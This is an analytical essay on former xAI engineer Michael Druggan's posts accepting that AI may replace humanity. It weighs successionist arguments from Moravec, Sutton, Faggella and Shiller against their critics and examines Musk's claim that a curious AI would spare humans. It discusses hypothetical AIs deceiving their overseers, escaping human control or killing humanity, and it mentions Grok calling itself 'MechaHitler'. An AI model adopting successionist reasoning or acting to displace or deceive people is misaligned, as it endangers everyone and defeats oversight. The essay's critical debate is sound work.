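# Michael Druggan and the view that AI may succeed humanity

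## What Druggan posted and how he left xAI

Michael Druggan is reportedly a former engineer at xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in 2023. He attracted attention with a few short posts on X, Musk's social media platform, in which he accepted that AI might take humanity's place. According to reports, he lost his job in 2025 after posting such views. A copy of some of his words survives, with a link to his account. The evidence about his job is much weaker. Searches found no announcement by Druggan, statement from xAI or remark by Musk about the departure, and no document has surfaced that gives his job title, projects or dates of employment. Such statements may still exist, since posts on X are easy to delete and hard to search.

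xAI, where Druggan reportedly worked, was a young rival of OpenAI, and its chatbot, Grok, competed with ChatGPT for much the same users. Musk controlled the company tightly, and a September article in Fortune (2025) noted that it had no publicly disclosed independent board. In July 2025 he had presented a new version of the chatbot, Grok 4, which he called the smartest AI in the world, according to Fortune (2025). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

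### Superintelligence, alignment and successionism

Druggan's posts use "superintelligence" in the technical sense, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. He abbreviates it as ASI, for artificial superintelligence. The word has recently gained a looser political use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* that President Trump had ordered that AI be called "super intelligence", and that Musk would rename his AI business to match. That label also covers chatbots that are not superintelligent in the technical sense.

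Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour fit human intentions or interests. Intentions and interests can conflict, because an AI that carries out a reckless instruction does what its user intended but may leave that user worse off. The problem is more serious with a superintelligence, because people might be unable to correct a system that is more capable than they are and has different aims.

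Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for AI to take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) says its adherents see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They object to aligning AI with human values because they think AIs could become our moral superiors. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises events on the subject, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI valuable enough that humans should be willing to hand it the future.

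The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes successionism more broadly than the definition used here, including ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as inevitable as well as those that present it as desirable or heroic. Under the definition used here, predicting that replacement is inevitable is not successionism, because a person can predict it and dread it. Someone may also find human extinction acceptable without thinking it good, and Druggan made roughly this distinction when another user pressed him.

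### The exchange on X

The exchange survives in a transcription that an onlooker posted online. It gives Druggan's replies in order but leaves out the post he was answering, the other users' names and all dates.

Druggan's first reply begins "it won't and that's ok". What "it" refers to is uncertain without the earlier post, but he goes on to say that humans can "pass the torch to the new most intelligent species in the known universe", which narrows the possibilities. Another user evidently took this as acceptance of human deaths and answered that they would prefer their child to live. Druggan replied "Selfish tbh" (to be honest).

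A third user then said that Druggan regarded human replacement and extinction as an upside. Druggan disagreed, writing that in his ideal future humans "coexist peacefully with ASI" and that he did not think extinction was "an upside in and of itself". But he held that superintelligence is valuable enough to be "a risk worth taking".

Druggan's stated order of preference is fairly clear. He would most like coexistence, but he would rather build superintelligence and risk extinction than go without it. It would be wrong to report him as saying that human extinction is good, though his denial doesn't take back his first reply. Taken alone, the clarification that this is "a risk worth taking" could come from someone who would regard extinction as a catastrophe but thinks the odds or the prize good enough, much as a patient might accept an operation that could kill them. "That's ok" reads more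 naturally as a judgement that it would be all right if AI did replace us, so the first reply is successionist on its most natural reading.

Druggan argues very little in the exchange. He doesn't say how large a risk he would accept, who would be entitled to accept it on everyone else's behalf, or what makes a superintelligence so valuable. "Most intelligent species" suggests that he values intelligence itself, but a phrase in a social media reply is poor evidence for a theory of value. "Selfish" implies that a parent's preference for their own child should give way to something larger. Druggan may well believe that, or he may have been needling a stranger. He also doesn't mention alignment or use Faggella's phrase in these lines. Other successionists have developed positions on these points, but their positions are not evidence of his.

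A fragment of another post has also circulated. Druggan was apparently discussing what would happen to human control once superintelligence existed, and he wrote that "a non-benevolent one probably just kills us". One reader thought the post made a sensible conditional claim, that if superintelligences exist and the world changes at their speed, slow-moving humans could hardly keep making the consequential decisions about economic policy and law. Another took the sentence to imply "and that would be a good thing", based on what they recalled of Druggan's other posts, though they allowed that they might be misremembering. In the sentence itself, Druggan predicts an outcome without expressing approval, and his explicit statement that extinction is not an upside in itself counts against reading approval into it.

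The transcription doesn't show that Druggan wrote any of these lines while he worked at xAI. The link published with it leads to a post on an account in his name. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and this post's number corresponds to 24 March 2026, months after his reported departure. The whole exchange may have taken place that month, or the link may lead only to the clarification or to a later post in which he returned to an older argument.

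### The departure

The story that xAI fired Druggan for his posts combines three claims: that he left, that the company fired him, and that it did so because of the posts. He could have left without being fired, or been fired for another reason.

The claim that Druggan left xAI is the easiest to believe, if only because it assumes the least. It rests on onlookers' accounts, without confirmation from Druggan or the company. A departure in 2025 would not suggest any particular cause, because people were leaving xAI that year for various reasons. Fortune reported that a co-founder, the general counsel and the finance chief were among those who left.

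An employee who leaves after a controversial post has not necessarily been fired. According to Windows Central, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, wrote on X that the company had told him to delete a post ranking AI models for coding or be fired, and that he had resigned. This first-hand account gives only his side. There is no comparable account of Druggan's exit, so the evidence does not show whether he was fired, was forced out or resigned.

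The reason Druggan left is the least certain part of the account. An undated discussion titled *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction* appears on the forum of Latenode, a seller of automation software. The person who started it had seen news of such a firing and wanted to know more. Nobody in the discussion names the employee or quotes the tweet, so it may not concern Druggan. One participant mentions contract clauses on public statements and investors' concerns, and another guesses that the company had given warnings first. A third, who recommends Latenode's product for monitoring what employees post, admits to not having seen the tweet. None of them claims any knowledge of xAI's decision. The discussion is at most evidence that a story of this kind was circulating.

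The timing also doesn't support the claim that Druggan's posts led to his departure. If he left in 2025, nothing he wrote in March 2026 can have been the reason. Earlier posts might have been, but showing that would require their text and dates, as well as a statement from Druggan or xAI about why he left.

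## The case for accepting an AI successor, and the objections

Successionists can make three claims of increasing strength: that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, that it would be good, and that people ought to bring it about. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Someone can find the closing of a family firm acceptable without thinking it good, and an outcome can be good though nobody has a duty, or even a right, to bring it about.

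Druggan's posts support the claim that replacement would be acceptable, but not that it would be good. He came closest to saying what people should do when he called superintelligence "a risk worth taking", but he was recommending a gamble in which humans might survive.

Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence replaces humanity, and let *C*, *R* and *H* be the values of coexistence, of replacement, and of a human future without superintelligence. Building it has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*C* + *pR* > *H*. Someone who thinks replacement is worthless (*R* = 0) should build only if *p* is below 1 − *H*/*C*. If coexistence were worth ten times as much as a purely human future, that person would accept any risk of replacement under 90 per cent. Someone who thinks replacement is at least as good as a purely human future, and coexistence better still, would build whatever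 the risk. Druggan puts coexistence first but never compares *R* with *H*, so his posts are consistent with either a belief that replacement would be acceptable or a willingness to gamble recklessly on coexistence. The formula also leaves out whose lives are at stake and whether those people agreed to the risk.

### Four fuller statements

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism an evolutionary form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argues that humans inherit both genes and a growing culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture changes faster than genes but still depends on human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will be able to continue without us, and Moravec expects humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Most of this is prediction, and his approval shows mainly in his descriptions of machines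 as humanity's children. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 passage in which Moravec looks forward to machines that we can take pride in as our descendants. In a 1995 interview, excerpted by Elon University, he denied that this would be extinction, any more than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation can impose a single view on humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton said the outcome could be good or bad, but he encouraged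 people to think positively about it, as a transition from living things that reproduce without understanding how they work to minds that can design other minds.

Daniel Faggella adds the condition that only an AI of sufficient value would count as a "worthy successor". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands him to claim that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Such a species would have an abundance of what Faggella calls "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively interprets as the spark of life. More sympathetic readers think Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the far future and leaves open whether AIs must take over.

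*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in *Bioethics* by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most careful argument. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty and self-defeating desires. He then adds the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are.

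Shiller defends this principle by appealing to one that most people already accept: we should not benefit ourselves at far greater cost to future generations, for example by heating the climate. The obvious objection is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. But large choices also affect who is born. The people of a hotter world would not have existed without the policies that heated it, so those policies did not make them worse off. If choosing the hotter world is still wrong, Shiller argues, the wrong must lie in choosing less well-being over more, and that gives us an equal reason to choose more when we can. An objector might say that we must not make the future worse than its present course but needn't make it better. Shiller answers that history has no settled course when its direction depends on the choice we are making.

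Shiller then argues that human lives are far from ideal, that artificial lives could come much closer, and that both would draw on the same land, energy and materials. He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction so that artificial beings can replace it. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have artificial children in place of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do but does not say that it is obligatory, and he grants that people may have a right to natural children. In a footnote he extends the reasoning to wild animals, and finds it about as plausible that we should replace them too. He also accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, which would show that at least one of its assumptions is false.

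The weakest step in Shiller's argument is probably his claim that replacement would not harm us too much. Many people would count giving up children, and any human future, among the largest sacrifices anyone could ask of them. If they are right, his principle doesn't apply, because it covers only improvements that require little sacrifice.

### The premises

These writings can be combined into an argument with four premises:

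1. Moral worth does not depend on species or on being biological.
2. A superintelligence could have more of what matters than humans have.
3. Value should be judged impartially, so attachment to one's own species or children carries no extra weight.
4. Binding such an AI to human interests would prevent some of that value.

Druggan implies premise 1 when he talks of passing the torch to another species. He states something close to premise 2 when he says that superintelligence is of great value, though he doesn't say it would have more value than humanity. He relies on something like premise 3 when he calls a parent selfish. Nothing in the exchange corresponds to premise 4, which has to come from other successionists.

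The four premises show at most that replacement could be good. An argument that people have a duty to bring it about needs a further premise about what they owe to beings who do not yet exist. Shiller's principle is one candidate.

### Whether the successor would have anything of value

Opponents of successionism often accept premise 1. The essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. Biology might still matter indirectly, if consciousness depends on something that only living bodies do. Shiller replies that interactions between neurons seem to control everything we do. If artificial parts can perform the same functions, a machine made of them would behave like us, and we would have considerable reason to think it had similar experiences.

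That reasoning works best for a machine that copies the workings of the brain, and less well for one that reaches superhuman performance another way. Shiller himself thinks it very reasonable to hold that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind. He adds that such doubts don't affect the moral question. He is right, but anyone deciding whether to hand over the world would also need to know whether the machines had minds.

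Premise 2 depends on what "matters" means. For Shiller it is mainly well-being. Sutton, speaking to the magazine Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), named understanding, intelligence and consciousness, which he said could continue "without meat humans". Druggan's phrase about the most intelligent species suggests intelligence alone, which is the hardest of these to defend as a measure of worth. Intelligence helps a being achieve its goals, whatever they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might spend eternity covering planets with identical crystals. David A. Price, in a Wall Street Journal essay on the people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics", objects that their view treats intelligence as a right to rule. Humans do not accept such a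 right among themselves, and a gifted mathematician has no claim on a less intelligent neighbour's house.

Shiller avoids the problem of worthless goals by assuming that designers can choose their successors' characters, which comes close to assuming that much of the alignment problem is already solved. Successionists who would welcome whatever superintelligence emerges cannot make the same assumption.

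Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox essay on successionists, objects that value is always value *to* someone. This counts against theories that equate value with a quantity such as complexity, which could increase across a galaxy without anyone's life going better. The objection is weaker against Shiller, because a happy machine would be someone to whom things could have value. But Samuel's point can also be taken to mean that the people doing the valuing have no reason to set aside their own standpoint, which challenges premise 3.

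### Partiality towards one's own kind

Sutton invites people to stop thinking as humans and take "the point of view of the universe". The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that there is no such point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. He held that they matter to one another, and that someone's being human can be a reason to help them, even without a theory of what makes humans special. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would go better without us. He thought humans could reasonably resist them without first refuting their calculations, and that it would be fair to ask a human who supported the aliens which side they were on.

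The philosopher Peter Singer replied that people also ask which side you are on in ethnic and religious conflicts, where the question serves to silence criticism. Singer popularised the charge of speciesism, which means giving members of one's own species greater moral weight because of their species. His reply works well against anyone who thinks loyalty to the species settles every question. It is a much weaker argument that a parent is prejudiced in wanting their child to live, since most moral theories, including many impartial ones, allow parents to favour their own children.

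*Why I Am Not a Successionist* also argues from the family. Its author prefers relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. This preference would not justify tormenting conscious AIs that already existed, any more than loving one's children justifies robbing someone else's. Declining to create those AIs is easier to defend, because beings who never exist cannot have a grievance. Under Shiller's principle, there would still be a reason to create them, but he says that people who ignore it may have done nothing wrong.

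Shiller's argument also doesn't support calling the parent in Druggan's exchange selfish. He sees "something selfish" in the fear of being replaced, but he asks people to forgo future children, while the parent was talking about a child who was apparently already alive.

Successionists rely on partiality too. Moravec calls machines "progeny" and Sutton calls them "offspring," which encourages people to feel a parent's pride in them. That pride makes sense only if kinship matters. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien and horrifying. Patel answered that kinship would not be enough to reassure him, since Nazis were human and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

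### Control, the claims of the living and cosmic trends

Sutton's case for premise 4 is partly moral. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as mere slaves. This argument applies only if those AIs are moral patients, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Restraining a mind that wants something else does resemble slavery, but forming a mind so that it cares about people is closer to raising a child. Patel made this comparison in the interview, saying that parents should not script their children's careers but do try to give them good values. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone could agree on, but he accepted that people might teach AIs general principles. He also thought it very important that any change be voluntary.

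A successionist could answer that designing a contented servant is worse than restraining an unwilling one. That is a serious worry if the AI is conscious, but an AI could care whether humans survive without being anyone's servant. And if a superintelligence could use the resources of other planets and stars, it would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans. So even if premise 4 is true, it may provide only a weak reason for letting humanity disappear.

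Even if replacing humanity produced a large gain in value, people who are already alive would still have moral claims. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though those five already exist. The beneficiaries of human extinction would mostly be beings that nobody has yet made. A defender of Druggan's "risk worth taking" might reply that imposing a risk is different from killing, and that drivers impose risks on pedestrians every day. But those risks are small, the law limits them, and pedestrians also benefit from roads. A gamble with extinction would expose everyone, including people who had refused it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Jacobin that Sutton and like-minded people want to play "dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

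Successionists sometimes appeal to the direction of cosmic history instead. In the abstract of his lecture *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggested that AI can be seen as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that people should therefore welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor object that a cosmic trend does not create a duty. Physicists expect the stars to burn out, but nobody concludes that we should make that happen sooner. If succession were inevitable, there would also be little point in urging people to bring it about.

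Sutton's remarks are easier to defend as advice about how to feel about something we cannot prevent, but that defense depends on whether we can prevent it. His fourth step, that the most intelligent beings gain power over time, is doubtful as a general law, since the cleverest people seldom run governments. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and other animals. His first step describes a failure of political agreement, but governments have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies.

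### Three ways humanity could end

In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these views, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Torres argues that people in Silicon Valley who speak of preventing human extinction often mean only final extinction, and would accept or even welcome terminal extinction once successors exist. Moravec's comparison with parents and children fits this pattern, since he denies that we would be extinct so long as our machines lived on.

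Suppose first that people freely choose to have no children and leave conscious, flourishing AIs behind. This would be terminal extinction without final extinction. Shiller recommends it, it meets Sutton's condition that change be voluntary, and Druggan's "that's ok" clearly covers it. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could also give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. Someone who rejects premise 3 might find this ending sad and still think that people had a right to choose it. But it is hard to imagine billions of people all making that choice without pressure.

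In the second case, equally conscious and flourishing AIs kill everyone. In Torres's categories this is again terminal extinction without final extinction, because the categories depend on who is left, not on how the others died. Shiller rejects this case outright. Sutton's insistence on voluntary change should lead him to reject it too, although Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist the succession. Successionists who care only about the total amount of value would have to accept the killing if the total were high enough. Druggan's position is harder to place, because he can accept a risk of extinction without approving of the result.

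In the third case, machines that feel nothing replace us. They might prove theorems and fill the galaxy with engineering, but no one would be there to enjoy any of it. If unconscious machines count as successors, this is still only terminal extinction, and Torres lists superintelligent AIs as examples of successors without specifying that they must be conscious. On any theory in which value depends on experience, it would be as bad as final extinction. Shiller's assumptions exclude this case. Moravec expected machine awareness to develop into consciousness, and Sutton hoped consciousness would be among the things that outlast us, so neither was recommending an unfeeling successor. Faggella could accept one only if potentia is valuable without experience. Someone who valued intelligence for its own sake could accept one without hesitation. Druggan's words about the most intelligent species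 could be read that way, but he doesn't mention consciousness in the exchange.

Druggan's own ideal was peaceful coexistence. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, calls this kind of position the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible. Torres argues that in a world run by superior beings, humans would be useless and would use up resources that those beings wanted for something else, so humans would soon die out. This assumes that the successors would keep us only if we were useful. They might instead keep us because they cared about us, as people care for elderly relatives who no longer work. But someone would have to make sure that they did care, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do. Druggan's preferred future therefore depends on at least some of the alignment that other successionists reject.

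## What Musk and xAI have said about AI and humanity

Druggan did not explain how humans and superintelligence would come to coexist. Musk says he also wants them to coexist, and since founding xAI he has had a theory about how they would. His worry about human survival predates the company, and he traces it to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a party he attended in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, given by Musk and his then wife, where Musk and Larry Page argued into the early hours. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page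 called him a "specieist", which Tegmark explains as someone who treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

Tegmark's account of the party doesn't include Musk's answer to the insult. The SSC Podcast (2024) repeats a Business Insider report that places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday celebration and quotes him as replying, "Well, yes, I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude." Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, gives the same reply but dates it to 2013, so the quarrel may have happened more than once. Musk accepted that he favours humans, but that doesn't commit him to Tegmark's version of the charge, since someone can care more about humans without thinking that silicon makes a mind inferior.

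Musk gave a harsher account in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he told the court that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that "insane". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk also testified that OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, exists because of Page's insult.

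In Tegmark's account, Page predicts a good outcome and says nothing about accepting extinction. The argument lasted for hours, so Page may have both predicted a good outcome and said he accepted extinction. But the more damning remark, about extinction, comes from Musk's memory, and Musk had a legal interest in presenting OpenAI's founding as an effort to protect humanity.

### The curiosity argument

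Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with the aim to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). Two days later, he explained why he thought this aim was safe, saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He considered human-level AI inevitable and wanted to help shape it because he thought he could not influence the outcome as a spectator.

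He returned to the argument in February 2026, in a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The transcript, published by Patel, in *Elon Musk*, fills in some of the steps. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that aims to understand the universe must seek the truth and be curious about everything.
2. A curious AI prefers interesting things to dull ones.
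3. Humanity is more interesting than its absence. Musk doubted in 2023 that all the other planets, moons and asteroids together were as interesting.
4. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells, and would cost it the chance to see how humans develop.
5. The AI would therefore keep humanity and want to watch it grow.

The conclusion is too strong, because being interested in something is different from caring about it. A biologist may find mice fascinating and still infect them with a disease to see what happens. Shin mentions the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but keeps five people alive to torture. Less cruelly, an AI might keep a few thousand humans in a reserve and manage their breeding. Humans would survive in these cases, but they would have no freedom and their welfare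 would depend on what the AI was trying to find out.

Patel raised a similar problem, pointing out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them. Asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, he said Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would remind it: "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy." If Musk has to tell Grok to care about people, curiosity alone isn't enough to protect them.

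The third step also makes the comparison too easy, because an AI choosing what to do with the Earth would have many options besides humans and bare rock. Patel asked why it wouldn't find its own creations more interesting than humans. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, but as Patel said, the AI could build a million different kinds. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that an AI wondering where humanity will go could most easily settle the question by making sure that humanity goes nowhere.

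Musk's fourth step is more persuasive, since an AI that could use other planets' resources would lose little by sparing Earth. But that gives it a reason to spare humans only if it values them at least slightly and they don't get in its way.

Another problem is giving an AI the right aim in the first place. Patel noted that scientists in Nazi Germany sought the truth about physics while serving a murderous state, and that an AI might get its physics right while lying to the people who oversee it. Musk answered that engineers need better tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origin. He called his hopes for Grok "only probabilities" and said that trying was better than not trying, a more modest claim than saying that a curious AI would be safe. Grok's record gives some reason for that modesty. In July 2025, the day before xAI demonstrated Grok 4, the chatbot attacked Jews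 and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. The incident is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but xAI was already struggling to control the character of a much weaker system.

### From the Grok 4 launch to the courtroom

At the Grok 4 demonstration, Musk asked whether an intelligence far greater than ours would be "bad or good for humanity", and predicted that it would most likely be good. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, saying, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

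Musk had been talking about a future in which machines do all the work and the human economy looks quaint, so by "bad" he might have meant a loss of purpose. He also imagined himself still alive to watch. He expressed curiosity and some resignation, but he didn't say that a bad outcome would be acceptable for everyone else. Out of context, his remark can sound like indifference to extinction.

In the 2026 interview, Patel asked why a dangerous AI wouldn't follow humans to Mars, which Musk wants to settle so that civilisation can survive a disaster on Earth. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that "the important thing is consciousness." He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and humans eventually to account for less than 1 per cent of all intelligence.

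A falling human share of total intelligence need not mean fewer people or worse lives. If human intelligence stayed constant while AI grew to more than 99 times as much, humans would make up less than 1 per cent of the total without losing anything. Musk's more important claim was that it would be foolish to assume people could control AI if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence. He said the most they could do was try to give it the right values. He named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably among far more capable machines, as a model of a good outcome.

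At the OpenAI trial that April, Musk likened advanced AI to a "very smart child" that parents can't control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also told the jury that AI could kill everyone, and Roytburg reports that he hoped for a future like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*. He argued that people seeking profit should not build AI, but later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May.

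### Where Musk and Druggan differ

Druggan and Musk both expect machines to surpass humans, say they would prefer coexistence, and see value in minds that aren't human. Druggan writes of passing the torch to the most intelligent species, while Musk wants to spread intelligence and consciousness through the universe.

Druggan and Musk also both accept a risk of extinction. Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and his company builds AI anyway. Druggan thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk, while Musk thinks that someone will build it whatever he does and that he therefore can't choose a human future without it. Rob Bensinger, an AI safety advocate whom Zvi quotes, disputes this, arguing that people can press for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

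Druggan and Musk should differ most clearly on whether a good future must include humans, but Musk's statements on this are mixed. Druggan wrote "that's ok" about a future in which AI replaces us. Musk says he called this view insane when Page took it. In the Patel interview, however, he said it would be good for intelligence to continue, "ideally" including human intelligence and consciousness, which makes including humans a preference rather than a condition. Patel then asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AIs to carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk said "Yeah", and added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to ensure that humans were "along for the ride."

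These answers fit a ranking in which humans and AI together come first, AI alone second, and a universe with no intelligence last. In Torres's terms, Musk would prefer terminal extinction to final extinction. Someone could agree with that ranking and still consider human extinction a catastrophe. Druggan goes further by calling the second outcome, AI alone, acceptable ("that's ok"). Judging by their words, neither man treats human survival as necessary for the future to have any value, but Musk treats it as something to secure, while Druggan seems willing to let it go.

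### Torres's reading of Musk

Émile Torres places Musk much closer to the successionists. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres argues that many leaders in Silicon Valley want superintelligent digital beings to replace biological humans, and the article's introduction names Musk among those who see this as progress. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* argues that Musk predicts AI will rule the world and is working to make it happen through xAI and the brain-implant company Neuralink. It also notes that he has compared a superintelligent AI to a "digital god". Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* cites his post that AI bots "will be more human than human", the slogan of the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*.

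Most of this evidence concerns what Musk expects and what he is building. Someone who expects a god may fear it rather than welcome it, and a slogan from a dystopian film is weak evidence of a philosophy. Neuralink could be evidence for either side. Musk told the court that its goal was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis", which would keep humans involved. Torres could answer that people merged with machines would be the posthumans Musk's critics have in mind.

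Musk's remarks about consciousness and intelligence are better evidence for Torres's view, because in them he says what he values. But he also says repeatedly that he wants humans to survive, and he offers the curiosity argument as a reason to think they will, which he would have little need to do if he welcomed our replacement. Zvi, who is scathing about the interview, concludes that Musk isn't "a successionist per se" because he would still prefer humans to survive, though he doesn't seem very troubled by the alternative. The transcript supports the first point, but the second is a judgement about Musk's feelings, and his defeatism about control could be mistaken for indifference.

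### What a dismissal would show

Even if xAI dismissed Druggan over his posts, that would not prove that the company rejects successionism, because employers also dismiss people for causing embarrassment, revealing secrets or quarrelling with managers. Three other departures from xAI show how hard it is to infer a company's beliefs from who leaves it.

Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI in February 2025 over his ranking of coding models, a dispute unrelated to humanity's future. He had placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below three OpenAI models and marked its position as still to be determined. By his account, xAI objected that he had acknowledged Grok 3's existence, although Musk had already discussed it in public. Windows Central reports that Musk responded to the resignation with "That's weird", so the ultimatum De Kraker describes may not have come from Musk.

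In January 2026, the xAI engineer Sulaiman Ghori said on the podcast *Relentless* that the company had used a technically temporary land lease for its data centres because this was the fastest way to get permits, and that one person was rebuilding core software with about 20 AI agents. He left the company the following week. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* says many people believe xAI fired him for being too candid, but his exit was officially described as a departure and the company did not comment. The timing suggests a connection, but many other people were also leaving xAI, and half of its founding team had gone by February, as Fortune's *X-odus* (2026) reported.

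Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who now leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he had complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety would lead to unlawful acts, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

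Kim also claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. If so, a manager could fire someone against Musk's wishes. Zvi reports that after xAI's former safety team left, Musk dismissed such teams as powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders, and said that safety was everyone's job at xAI. A person can want safety tests and still distrust a separate safety team, but engineers may then not know who can stop an unsafe release.

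If Kim's allegations and the story about Druggan were both true, xAI would have fired one engineer for worrying about the danger to humanity and another for accepting it. A dislike of employees who cause trouble might explain both decisions, but a shared belief about human survival would not.

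## How people reacted, and how common the view is

Public reaction to Druggan's posts seems to have been small, and most of the surviving responses come from people writing under pseudonyms. An AI safety blogger ended a long review of the week's AI news by quoting Druggan's fragment about a non-benevolent superintelligence, under a heading about people who are less worried that AI will kill everyone. The blogger presented it as a reminder that "people like this exist" but didn't argue against it. The reader who found Druggan's post sensible asked what was wrong with it.

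That reader could imagine good futures in which a single superintelligence prevents anyone from building a rival but otherwise leaves people a lot of freedom. The reader doubted that this would count as humans staying in control. Someone else answered that losing control is different from delegating. A client who hires a fund manager can take the money back, but someone who has lost control can't reverse the arrangement, even if the manager is kind. On this view, humans might let AIs run most things for a while and keep the option of taking charge again as humans became more capable. Druggan's image of passing the torch, by contrast, suggests a permanent handover.

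Another commenter, writing from memory, described Druggan as loudly unconcerned about existential risk. The person who searched for his actual words nearly gave up because, by their rough estimate, 95 per cent of his posts were about bodybuilding, including friendly messages congratulating other people on their lifts. So AI succession may have been a side topic on his account.

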